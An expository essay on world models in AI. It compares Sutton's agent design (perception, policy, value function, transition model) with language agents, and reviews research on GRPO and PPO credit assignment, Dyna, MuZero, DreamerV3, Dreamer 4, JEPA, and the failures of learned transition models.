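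A network can contain information that doesn't influence what it does, and this seems to be the lesson that carries over best. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) therefore counts a language model as having a world model only if researchers can recover a property of the world from the language model's internal activity and show that its predictions depend on that activity. Othello-GPT met both conditions.

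Language models acting as agents often fail to use information they hold internally about which actions would turn out better. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied three open models as they found their way through a small grid with hidden obstacles and shopped on a simulated website. They trained probes to predict, from each model's internal activity, which available actions would lead to better outcomes. On the grid, the probe identified the best action while the model chose a worse one in 34 to 58 percent of situations, and the reverse happened in less than 2 percent. In the shop, only the probe was right in 40 to 44 percent of situations, and only the model was right in 8 to 13 percent.

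A probe trained on correct answers may compute part of the answer itself, rather than read it from the model. Luo and colleagues therefore compared the probe with a rule that ranked moves by straight-line grid distance and ignored obstacles. The probe still ranked moves correctly where a detour made the rule misleading. They also changed the models' activity in the way it naturally changes when one action is better than another. This raised the largest model's average score in the shop from 0.358 to 0.452 out of 1.

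An agent's mistakes are therefore weak evidence that it does not know the consequences of its actions. Much of these models' shortfall came from failing to use their predictions of outcomes when choosing actions. This fits Sutton's complaint that such a model chooses words or actions separately from any prediction about the world, but it conflicts with his claim that the model contains no such prediction.

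### Asking a model what an action will cause

A more direct test is to give a language model a situation and an action and ask it to predict the result. The model serves as a simulator, and its prediction is compared with what happens in the environment. This meets Sutton's demand for a prediction that the world can prove wrong.

Early results were mixed. *Qwen-AgentWorld*, which introduces a benchmark for such predictions called AgentWorldBench, cites a 2024 evaluation that found ordinary language models unreliable as simulators of text games. Unreliable predictions can still be useful. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which surveys research on text simulators, describes a 2023 experiment with Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks. A LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters predicted the result of each possible move, and a search program used its predictions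 to compare sequences of moves. Together they produced better plans than GPT-4, a much stronger model, produced by reasoning step by step. Meta had trained LLaMA only to predict the next token, so its ability to simulate Blocksworld came from text prediction, though the puzzle's rules are few and simple.

The survey also covers WebDreamer, which has a language model describe the result of each possible click on a website and then chooses the click with the most promising result. It needs no extra training, and it beat agents that chose their clicks without looking ahead, but its predictions got worse the further ahead it looked. *World Models* (2026), another survey, reports the same decline for language-model simulators in general.

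Long simulations go wrong partly because each predicted situation becomes the starting point for the next prediction. If errors are independent, a simulator that predicts each step with 99 percent accuracy has a 74 percent chance of getting 30 steps in a row right and a 37 percent chance of getting 100 right. The survey by Li and colleagues reports about 99 percent accuracy for single steps in structured text environments such as ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. But those simulators had received further training on records of the environments. The survey also notes that simulators' predictions diverge from what would really happen when an agent reaches situations unlike those in their training data.

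Some prediction failures come from missing information rather than a poor grasp of cause and effect. *From Word to World* (2025) notes that text environments hide part of their state. If nobody has listed the files in a folder, a simulator cannot predict what a command to list them will print, even with a perfect understanding of the command. It can only produce a plausible list and stay consistent with it. The study measures consistency over many steps as well as the accuracy of single predictions, because uses such as generating training data for agents depend on that consistency.

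Sutton accepts that a language model can predict what a person would say, but fine-tuning a model as a helpful assistant can weaken that ability. Developers often test agents on customers simulated by a language model. The survey by Li and colleagues describes an experiment that replaced GPT-4o as the simulated customer with a smaller model trained on 384,000 real conversations. The agents' success rate was sharply lower with the smaller model, because GPT-4o had been too cooperative.

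In this kind of test, language models often correctly predict the immediate result of a familiar action. This is evidence against Sutton's claim if it is read as a claim about what the models can predict. The results do not refute his other objection, that the model does not learn from a failed prediction.

### Forecasts of results and events

A model may have already read the answers to any test drawn from old material. Researchers can rule this out by asking about events that happened after its training ended.

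In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Xiaoliang Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can predict the results of experiments. They took summaries of recently published studies and changed the findings in a copy of each. The models and human neuroscientists had to pick the real version. A model's choice was the version to which it gave the higher probability. The models were right 81 percent of the time on average, and the experts 63 percent. Models trained only on next-token prediction did better than versions fine-tuned for conversation, which makes this unusually clean evidence for what text prediction can achieve.

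The findings were facts about brains, so the models were predicting more than what a scientist would say. But they only had to pick between two options, and the summary already described an experiment that someone had chosen to run. A model can do well on this test by recognising which result fits the pattern of a large literature.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with people on questions about world events whose answers nobody yet knows. Its main score is based on the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and answering 50 percent to every question scores 0.25. In October 2025, the institute reported a score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters, people chosen for their record of accurate forecasts. Extrapolating from the trend, it expected models to match superforecasters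 in late 2026.

Forecasts of this kind meet Sutton's requirement that a later event shows whether the prediction was right. They are a weaker test of whether a model can predict the effects of actions. A forecaster predicts an election or a price without influencing it, so a good score shows skill at estimating what will happen when the forecaster does not intervene. As in the hospital example, a model with that skill may still choose the wrong treatment.

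### Controlling a simulated body

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

Human text seldom spells out the consequences of a robot's movements, so controlling a robot is a demanding test of whether a model's knowledge extends beyond what people write. The 61 successes would be hard to explain if the model had only learned how people talk about moving. But the score does not measure how accurately the model predicted anything, because an agent that sees where its hand has ended up can correct a bad movement without having foreseen it. A theorem shows that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a transition model, but ten tasks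 with a success rate of 61 percent fall well short of such a range.

GPT-6.2 Astra's training also went beyond text, so its score does not show what next-token prediction contributed. To find out, researchers would have to test one model on the same tasks at successive stages of its training, starting before any reinforcement learning.

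## Policy, value function and perception

An agent has to work out what situation it is in, judge how well things are going and choose what to do. *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker* (Sutton, 2022) gives these jobs to separate components. Sutton called the design a common model because he thinks psychology, economics, control theory, neuroscience and AI already share it under different names. He kept what most of these fields agree on and left out anything specific to our world, including vision, physical objects and language.

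A central signal that Sutton calls the *subjective state* connects the four components. It summarises whatever in the agent's past helps it act and predict.

- Perception takes in each new observation and updates the state.
- The policy maps the state to an action.
- The value function maps the state to a number, the total future reward it predicts.
- The transition model predicts the next state and reward for a given action, and the agent uses it for planning.

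In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski base a research programme on this design. Their agent runs perception, the policy and the value function on every time step, and plans in the background when it has time. Perception and the policy together determine how fast the agent can react. Sutton admits that few existing agents have fully developed versions of all four components.

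### How perception builds a state

A single frame of an Atari video game shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Game-playing programs have therefore used the last four frames and the latest action as their state. This is a fixed rule that the designers chose for one kind of environment. A more general perception component updates the state step by step:

sₜ = u(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The function u combines the previous state, the last action and the new observation. All three matter in the terminal, where an agent usually gets the same blank reply whichever file it deletes. The previous state contains the list of files and the last action specifies which one was deleted, so the agent can work out the new list. The previous state contains what the agent needs from the past, so it doesn't have to reread its whole history.

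The state is subjective because the agent builds it from its own observations and actions, and it need not match how the environment works. In some designs it is a set of probabilities, such as an 80 percent chance that a package is installed. Perception also includes finding a useful description, as when a chess player looks at 32 pieces and sees threats and weak pawns.

Sutton avoids calling the transition model a "world model" because he thinks much of an agent's model of the world is in its perception. By this division, the board representation that researchers found inside Othello-GPT belongs mainly to perception, since it tracks the current position.

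Perception may also be the component that researchers understand least. Sutton and colleagues say that good hand-designed examples exist, but that it is still an open question how an agent should learn perception that best serves the other components.

### Learning from a change in prediction

The value of a state, V(s), is the total reward an agent can expect from that state onward if it keeps following its present policy. Designers often give later rewards less weight, multiplying them by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. The total from time t is then

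Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + … = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁

V(s) is the average of Gₜ over everything that could happen after s. Taking the average of both sides gives

V(s) = average of [r + γV(s′)]

where r is the next reward and s′ is the next state. A perfect value function satisfies this equation in every state, but an agent that is still learning has only estimates. After each step it can compare its old estimate, V(s), with a better-informed one, r + γV(s′), which takes into account the reward that arrived and the state that followed. The difference is the *temporal-difference error*:

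δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The agent then moves its old estimate a small part of the way toward the new one. The size of the move depends on a number α called the step size:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

*Subjective functions* (2025) traces this method, temporal-difference learning, to a paper that Sutton published in 1988. Sutton explained it to Patel with a chess player who captures a piece. Let the reward be 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, with γ = 1, so that the value of a position is the predicted chance of winning. The player rates its position at 0.50, takes a piece and rates the next position at 0.65. The game is still going, so there is no reward yet, and the error is

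δ = 0 + 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15

With a step size of 0.1, the estimate for the earlier position rises to 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.515, so the player learns from the capture long before the game ends.

The capture might have been a mistake. If the player then falls into a trap and rates the next position at 0.30, the error is −0.35, and the estimate for the position after the capture falls from 0.65 to 0.615. The same capture in a later game would produce an error of only 0.615 − 0.515 = 0.10. At the end of a game there is no later position to rate, so the last error is calculated from the result. A player who rates the last position at 0.90 and then wins gets an error of 1 − 0.90 = 0.10. These final errors tie the estimates to actual wins and losses. Sutton notes that neuroscientists have used the same kind of error to explain short bursts of the brain chemical dopamine.

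Patel asked how an agent could learn from a reward as distant as the sale of a start-up after ten years. Sutton answered that the same method applies. When founders make progress, their estimate of their chance of success rises, and this increase rewards the steps that led to it. The table illustrates his example with invented figures, counting the sale as a reward of 1.

| Event | Estimated chance of success before | After | Error |
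|---|---|---|---|
| The founders build a working prototype | 0.01 | 0.03 | +0.02 |
| The first customers pay | 0.03 | 0.10 | +0.07 |
| The founders lose their best engineer | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| A large customer signs a contract | 0.06 | 0.40 | +0.34 |
| The founders sell the company | 0.40 | reward of 1 | +0.60 |

The errors add up to 0.99, which is the final reward minus the first estimate. With γ = 1 the sum always equals this difference, because each estimate in between is added once and subtracted once. Temporal-difference learning therefore splits the credit for a distant reward among the steps along the way, and steps that made success less likely get negative credit.

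This only works well if the estimates are sensible. First-time founders have never sold a company, so their estimates have to come from related experience or from other people. An agent that starts with the same estimate for every state gets no errors until its first attempt ends, and then adjusts only the estimate for the last state. Further attempts carry the information back one state at a time. Sutton and colleagues speed this up with *eligibility traces*, a short-term memory of recent states that lets one error update the estimates for many of them.

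### How the error changes the policy

The same error also trains the policy. If δ is positive, the agent makes the action it took more probable in that state, and if δ is negative, less probable:

θ ← θ + βδ∇log π(a|s)

Here θ stands for the policy's weights and β is another step size. The last term is the direction in which to change the weights to make action a more probable. For example, a policy might keep one adjustable score for each of five moves, all equally likely at first. With β = 1, the capture's error of 0.15 raises the probability of the capture from 20 to about 22.5 percent.

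On average, the temporal-difference error after an action equals the action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. A player with a 95 percent chance of winning may blunder, drop to 80 percent and still win. A player that learned only from the result would usually reinforce the blunder. The temporal-difference error is −0.15 and counts against the blunder immediately.

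Sutton's early example of success with temporal-difference learning is TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which by his account beat the world's best players. But he told Patel that AlphaGo did not use the method and instead learned from the final result of each game. So a program can learn a long game without temporal-difference learning, given enough games.

### The parts of a language agent

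Language agents have counterparts to some of these components. The table compares Sutton's design with a typical language agent trained with GRPO, a method that compares several attempts at the same task.

| Component | Sutton's design | Typical language agent |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | A state that the agent updates at every step | The context: the text of the task and the session so far |
| Policy | A fast mapping from state to action | The language model |
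| Value function | A prediction of future reward at every step | None |
| Transition model | A separate component, learned from the agent's own actions | No separate component, only what the language model has learned about results |

The context is closer to a full history than to a summary. The network's internal activity, computed from that text, largely serves as the state. Because the context grows with every turn, developers often shorten it. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents whose input contained the goal, the current observation, the available actions or objects, and the last five observations and actions. Keeping only the last five is a fixed rule, much like the one for Atari frames. Anything the agent saw earlier and has not come across since is therefore missing from its state.

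Missing information also makes it harder to tell which actions helped. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of research on this problem, gives a small proof. In it, a hidden fact always determines which of two actions an agent takes, and every attempt succeeds. The records are equally consistent with the first action being better or worse on average than the second. As in the hospital example, more records of the same kind would not show which action is better.

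A typical language agent has no value function, but Luo and colleagues' probes suggest that the underlying model may hold similar information and often fail to use it. In Sutton's design, by contrast, the value function's output trains the policy directly.

In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview, Sutton said of the fluid, capable use of language that "it's like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He called it an important part of intelligence but not all of it, and he was not referring to one of the four components in the design. Sequoia's summary of the episode says instead that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. Sutton didn't explain how he arrived at the figure, so it is best read as a rough opinion. In the same answer he called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough.

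### One score for a whole attempt

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as rapidly becoming the standard method for training agents. The name stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization. Attempt i in a group, with reward rᵢ, receives the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of 16 attempts pass the tests, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful attempt scores about +1.73 and each failed one about −0.58. To keep the model from changing too quickly, training limits how much an update can gain by changing a token's probability and penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself.

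The group's average reward is in effect an estimate of the value of one state, the start of the task. Before the division, an attempt's score is its reward minus that estimate. All the temporal-difference errors in the attempt would add up to the same total. GRPO gives this total to every token, without working out which steps contributed to it.

*ProCAP* (2026) points out that GRPO therefore rewards harmful turns in attempts that succeed and penalises useful turns in attempts that fail. The problem gets worse as attempts get longer. Zhang cites a setup for repairing software in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. If one bad command near the start ruins such an attempt, dozens of sensible commands after it get the same negative score.

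GRPO can still identify the bad command, because attempts that contain it fail more often and so score lower on average than attempts that use the alternatives. But each score also reflects everything else that differed between the attempts, so it can take a great many attempts to isolate the command's effect. Zhang calls the method a crude approximation that works for shorter attempts.

### Why developers dropped the value function, and why some are restoring it

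An older method, PPO, trains a network called a *critic* to learn a value function alongside the policy. The Chinese company DeepSeek chose GRPO instead for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI Team, 2025) gives two reasons. A critic is usually about as large as the policy, which adds a lot of memory and computation. The critic also has to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer, which is hard because a reasoning model may later contradict or revise what it has written.

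The team compared the two methods on mathematics problems. PPO scores each token by adding up the temporal-difference errors from that point on, with weights that shrink by a factor λ at each step. With γ = 1, the score is

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

If λ is 0, a token's score depends only on the next change in the critic's prediction. If λ is 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and the score is the final reward minus the critic's estimate at that token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with the common setting of 0.95, but came close with λ = 1. At 0.95, a change in prediction 100 tokens later has a weight of only 0.6 percent, so the scores of early tokens in a long answer depend almost entirely on the critic's predictions from unfinished text. PPO's improvement without these intermediate predictions is evidence against temporal-difference learning for long written reasoning, at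 least with the critic in this test.

An agent that uses tools may be easier to judge partway through, because the environment replies after each turn. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) measured how a critic's predictions varied within 2,048 attempts by a search agent. Differences between turns, rather than within them, accounted for a median of 89.5 percent of the variation. The figure comes from a single training run, but it suggests that a whole turn is often a more natural unit of action than a token. The player's estimate in the chess example also changes from one move to the next.

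An action can greatly change what an agent sees without changing its chance of success. Gao and colleagues note that an agent looking for a plate may open a cabinet and get a long list of irrelevant objects, while heating a mug may complete a necessary step but produce only a short confirmation. In one of their simulated science tasks, the agent had to focus on a non-living thing and then move it into a box. Focusing on the air left the task running but made success impossible, since air cannot be moved into the box. Critics from three training runs gave the situation predicted to follow this action values between 0.03 and 0.34, compared with 0.54 to 0.80 for going to the hallway. In the actual continuations, none of 24 attempts succeeded after the agent focused on the air, while 19 of 24 succeeded after it went to the hallway.

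Gao and colleagues tested whether what a critic had learned could improve the decisions of an agent trained with PPO on the household tasks in ALFWorld. At each step the agent proposed four actions, the researchers tried each distinct one in a copy of the environment, and the agent took the action whose result the critic rated highest. It completed 70.4 percent of 274 games this way, compared with 56.9 percent when it took the most common of its four proposals. A version that looked only for actions that finished the task at once reached 59.5 percent, so most of the improvement came from the critic's ratings of situations partway through the task.

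The critic was often unreliable in close cases. The researchers also estimated each action's chance of success by playing several continuations. By these estimates, the critic ranked only 57 percent of 195 pairs correctly, while guessing would get 50 percent. It got 71 percent right among the quarter of pairs it rated furthest apart. A critic like this can help an agent avoid serious mistakes, but it can't reliably rank reasonable options.

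Results from full training runs don't settle whether agents need a critic. With similar amounts of practice, PPO reached 63.5 percent on ALFWorld and GRPO reached 59.5 percent. On ScienceWorld, the set of science tasks, PPO reached 39.3 percent and GRPO 35.2 percent. But the researchers ran GRPO only once in each environment, and PPO's three runs on ALFWorld ranged from 52.2 to 70.1 percent. GiGPO, a relative of GRPO that also has no critic, reached 78.1 percent on ALFWorld in its single run. Three refinements of PPO reached about 86 to 87 percent on ALFWorld, but two of them reached only 21 and 25 percent on ScienceWorld, and training broke down for the one that scored 21 percent.

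Other recent work tries to reduce the compute critics need and make their estimates more precise. Turn-PPO, from 2025, estimates one value for each turn. *VETTA* (2026) combines values for turns with values for tokens, and on all four of its benchmarks it had a higher overall success rate than methods with and without critics. In tests on ALFWorld and a simulated shop, a critic with only two blocks of layers did better than one with the network's full depth. This weakens DeepSeek's first objection, since a useful critic may not need to be as large as the policy.

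Researchers are also trying to fix GRPO's scores without a full value function. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for the part of an attempt that mattered most and gives extra credit only to the tokens there. Zhang's survey counts 56 methods for assigning credit in language-model training that were published between January 2024 and July 2026. Of these, 35 deal at least partly with agents.

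An agent trained with a critic, or value function, may not keep it after training. Gao and colleagues use only the policy once training is over, so the finished agent no longer has a value function with which to judge whether its last action helped. In Sutton and colleagues' design, the value function runs and learns on every step for as long as the agent operates.

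## The transition model: learning what follows from an action, and planning with it

Sutton's value function learns from changes in its own predictions of reward. His transition model learns from what the environment does after each action, which provides far more information. An agent with such a model can compare actions before taking any of them, which researchers call *planning*.

### Learning from every step

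At each step the agent predicts the next state and reward, observes the real ones, and adjusts its model to reduce the error. Suppose the can-collecting robot in Sutton and Barto's textbook estimates a 70 percent chance that its battery will stay high during a search, and this time the battery drops. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way toward 0, to 63 percent. If the battery had stayed high, the estimate would have risen to 73 percent.

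Most environments have too many states for a separate estimate of each. A neural network then assigns probabilities to the possible results and trains on the same kind of loss as a language model:

loss = −log p(sₜ₊₁, rₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

A transition model predicts the next state, which the agent observes one step later, so the model's training target doesn't depend on any other estimate. The value function, by contrast, is trained toward r + γV(s′), which includes the agent's own estimate of the next state's value.

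Rewards are often rare. A robot that takes 500 steps to reach its charger may receive a single reward, but it can check its transition model after every step, even on attempts when it never finds the charger. The model also stays useful when the task changes. If the robot's owner starts rewarding it for delivering parcels, its old value function is little help, but its predictions of where each corridor leads are as accurate as before.

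### Dyna: practising on imagined steps

An agent can use the model to practise. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (1991) describes a design called Dyna, which repeats this loop:

1. The agent decides whether the next step will be real or imagined. A real step starts from its current state, and an imagined step can start from any state.
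2. The policy chooses an action.
3. The environment returns the next state and reward if the step is real. The transition model supplies them if it is imagined.
4. After a real step, the agent corrects the transition model.
5. After either kind of step, the agent calculates the temporal-difference error and uses it to update the value function and the policy.

Sutton tested Dyna in a maze on a six-by-nine grid. The agent could move in four directions, and when it reached the goal, it got a reward of 1 and returned to the start. He compared agents that took 0, 10 or 100 imagined steps for every real one. With 100 imagined steps, the agent had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip.

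A corridor with three squares, A, B and C, and a goal at the end shows why imagined steps help so much. All values start at zero, the discount factor is 0.9 and the step size is 0.5. On the first trip, only the last move produces an error, which raises the value of C to 0.5. An agent that learns only from real steps must walk the corridor again before the value of B can change. A Dyna agent can imagine moving from B to C. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so the value of B rises to 0.225. It can then imagine moving from A to B, which raises the value of A to about 0.10, so after a single trip it has learned which way to go from every square.

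In Sutton's maze, the agent without imagined steps had learned only the final move by the middle of its second trip. The agent with 100 imagined steps already had a policy for a large part of the maze.

Sutton also changed the maze partway through. In one test, he blocked a short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. The original version of Dyna earned almost nothing from then on, but two versions that learned a separate value for each action in each state found the new path after about 800 more steps. In another test, he opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps and left the old path in place. Only one version found the shortcut. It added a bonus to the reward for an action it had not tried for n steps:

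r + ε√n

Here ε is a small number that sets how much the agent explores. While the maze stayed the same, the agent earned slightly less reward with the bonus than without it.

The two tests involve opposite errors. If the model is too optimistic about an action, the agent takes it and discovers the error, but if the model is too pessimistic, the agent avoids the action, and the error can last indefinitely unless something makes the agent explore.

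### MuZero: predicting only what the search needs

Dyna stored its model in a table, which works for 54 squares but not for video. A network can learn to predict the next frame, but it may use much of its capacity on background details. Zhu notes that a model only needs to capture the properties that matter for its purpose, as a weather model does.

MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, takes this idea a long way. David Silver was one of its lead developers. MuZero has three learned functions:

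s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The function h turns the observations so far into an internal state. Given an internal state and a possible action, g predicts the reward and the next internal state. The function f produces a policy p and a value v from any internal state. In Sutton's terms, h is perception, g is the transition model, and f combines the policy and the value function.

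Before each move, MuZero searches through possible futures. It applies g to one candidate action after another and uses f to decide which branches to explore further. It then favours the move the search visited most often. In board games, each search ran 800 simulations.

During training, MuZero feeds five consecutive actions from recorded play into g, one at a time. At each step it compares the predicted reward with the real one, the predicted value with how the game went, and the predicted policy with the policy from the search. The loss doesn't require the internal state to look like the board. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can invent its own rules for the game if they lead to accurate planning.

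DeepMind's MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, even though AlphaZero had the rules of these games and MuZero's model was built without them. On 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was 2,041 percent, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100. R2D2, the best earlier program, had no transition model and scored 1,921 percent after nearly twice as much play.

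The researchers also tested whether planning was responsible for MuZero's performance. When they removed the search and trained the network on Ms. Pac-Man with a method that uses no model, it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. In Go, MuZero planned as well with its learned model as AlphaZero did with the true rules, even when both searched for 10 seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, extra search helped only slightly and stopped helping at about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this was because the model was less accurate in Atari. But MuZero also played Atari well with almost no search, because its policy had already learned from earlier searches.

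### DreamerV3: training a policy on imagined sequences

DreamerV3 is closer to Dyna. Its encoder compresses each image into a short code, and a memory combines past codes and actions (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, *Nature*). The network predicts the next code from the memory alone, then computes the actual code once it receives the image, and the loss penalises the difference. Further losses train the network to reconstruct the image and to predict the reward and whether the episode will continue.

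The policy learns only from imagined sequences. Each starts from a situation in the agent's recorded experience and runs for 16 steps, using codes instead of images. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, a reward 231 steps away still counts half as much as an immediate one, so 16 steps cover only a small part of the rewards that matter, and a value function estimates the rest. When the agent acts in the real environment, it takes the policy's action without looking ahead, so all its planning happens during training.

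Using the same training settings throughout, DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks. It was also the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human data or a sequence of easier lessons. A player has to obtain 12 items in order, including wood, tools and iron, in a landscape that is different every time. In an earlier account, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), Hafner and colleagues report that every agent they trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at normal speed. Each agent trained on one graphics processor for nine days. OpenAI's VPT, which learned from human play and then practised, used 720 processors for nine days. One setting made the task easier for DreamerV3 by letting it break blocks without holding a key down for a long time.

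The researchers tested which losses mattered by stopping some from shaping the network's codes. On 14 tasks, performance depended mostly on the loss for reconstructing images, and less on the losses for predicting rewards and values. This supports the case for learning from every observation, since an image arrives at each step whether or not a reward does.

### Predicting a summary instead of pixels

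A network trained to reconstruct every pixel may waste capacity trying to reduce errors on details that don't matter. For example, a car's camera might film a tree in the wind. The network keeps making errors on the leaves because their movements are unpredictable, even though those movements make no difference to the driving.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a critic of relying on language models, proposed the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). It encodes the present scene and a later one as summaries, and trains a predictor to produce the second summary from the first. The loss measures the distance between the predicted and actual summaries, so details that the encoder leaves out don't add to it. According to the survey *Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, the purpose is to avoid modelling unpredictable noise. Meta's video model V-JEPA 2 uses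 this design.

An encoder could make its summaries perfectly predictable by giving every scene the same one, but they would then be useless. DreamerV3 guards against a similar problem by reconstructing images and by switching off the loss on code predictions once that loss is small enough. JEPA does not reconstruct images, so it needs another safeguard.

MuZero also ignores leaves, but it does so because its internal state needs to contain only what helps predict rewards, values and moves. That state may therefore lack information a new task would require. JEPA is meant to keep whatever is predictable about a scene, even if it doesn't affect the present reward.

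### How much experience must be the agent's own

DreamerV3 learned from playing Minecraft itself, but its successor, Dreamer 4, trained without interacting with the game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained it on 2,541 hours of gameplay video, along with every key press and mouse movement, that OpenAI had paid people to record. The network first learned to predict the video from the actions. It then learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards. Finally, it improved its policy by reinforcement learning on imagined sequences, with the transition model fixed.

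The researchers then let the agent play 1,000 one-hour games. It made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent of them and found a diamond in 0.7 percent. Earlier agents restricted to recorded data had never found a diamond. An agent built on Gemma 3, a Google model trained on text and images, made the pickaxe in 11 percent. With imitation alone, starting from the video predictor also worked better than starting from Gemma 3. For this task, learning to predict how a world responds to actions prepared the agent better than general training on text and images, even though Gemma 3 had been trained with far more data and computing power.

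An agent can therefore learn the consequences of actions from recordings of people acting, without acting itself. Dreamer 4 learned this way, but it did not need less experience overall than DreamerV3. At 20 frames a second, its recordings contain about 183 million steps, compared with the 100 million that DreamerV3 took itself.

Most of that experience may not need action labels. Hafner and colleagues trained further models on all the video but gave them the players' actions for only part of it. They measured how much more closely each model's predictions matched the real video than those of a model trained without actions. Actions for 100 hours gave 85 to 100 percent of the improvement from using actions for all 2,541 hours, depending on the measure of image quality. Actions for 10 hours gave 53 to 75 percent. In another test, the model received actions only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape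 and achieved about 76 to 80 percent of the improvement in two other regions that look very different. These tests measured only prediction quality, and the agent that found diamonds had learned from all the action labels.

The researchers also guarded against the kind of error that makes an imitator too confident about boxes it opens at random. They trained the transition model's predictions on clips chosen without regard to success, because a model trained mainly on clips in which players succeeded would have predicted success too often. They let the agent's current task influence the predicted video only through the agent's actions. Otherwise the model could have learned that players looking for diamonds tend to find them, whatever they do.

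*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview since updated to cover Dreamer 4, compares how Dreamer 4 and language models are trained. Both are first trained to predict a large body of human data, then trained further with reinforcement learning. In this second stage, Dreamer 4 trains only on sequences generated by its world model, whereas labs usually train language models with real tools.

### Where learned models fail

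Errors accumulate in these models as they do in language-model simulators. If errors are independent, a model that predicts each step correctly 98 percent of the time will get 50 steps in a row right only 36 percent of the time (0.98 to the 50th power).

DreamerV3 limits the problem by predicting only 16 steps ahead from a real situation. At the same accuracy, it would get all 16 right 72 percent of the time. MuZero searches again after every real move, so an error in one search does not carry over into the next.

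Planning makes a model's errors more harmful, because a planner looks for the action with the best predicted result, and the best prediction is often a mistake. Suppose one plan in 50 works, and a model correctly predicts whether a plan will work 98 percent of the time. Among 50 plans, it will usually identify the one that works, but on average it will also wrongly predict success for about one that fails. If only one plan in 500 works, the model wrongly predicts success for about ten bad plans for every good one it identifies. Searching through more plans doesn't help unless the model is accurate enough to distinguish good plans from bad ones.

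MuZero's policy partly protects it from this. *What model does MuZero learn?* (Jinke He and colleagues, 2023) found that MuZero's transition model predicted poorly for ways of playing that it had not seen. The search still worked because the policy steered it toward familiar actions, for which the model was more accurate. The model's poor predictions for unfamiliar play also limited how much planning could further improve the policy. Dreamer 4 has a comparable protection, since training penalises its policy for moving too far from one that imitates human players.

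Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) removed such protection in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* and found that successful agents can have poor transition models. They trained five agents to play Pong, a simple table-tennis game in which scores range from −21 to 21. They then froze each agent's transition model, so that it could no longer learn, and trained a new policy from scratch entirely inside it. The table shows how the original and new policies performed in the real game.

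| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained inside the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

When an outside program played inside the frozen models, the ball sometimes vanished or turned around in mid-air, and in one model the player's commands had no effect. The weakness also appeared beyond Pong when Lu and colleagues tested four of the agents on 26 Atari games, after about two hours of play in each. The new policies did worse in 22 to 26 of the games, depending on the agent. Each original agent was trained only once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but drops this large across several designs are unlikely to be due to chance.

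Lu and colleagues suggest that the original agents could play well with such models because an agent needs its model to be accurate only near its present way of playing, and new real experience keeps correcting the model. They tested this by freezing the models partway through training while the policies kept learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER was less affected, and Simulus did not get worse, so continued correction explains only part of the gap.

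Another possible cause is that the ball covers very few pixels, so a loss averaged over the whole image hardly changes if the ball disappears. Lu and colleagues increased the penalty for errors around the ball, which required someone to identify the ball as important. They then trained new models on a fixed set of recordings. Policies trained on images from these models scored 6 to 12 points higher for four of the five designs, though the best still averaged only −1.

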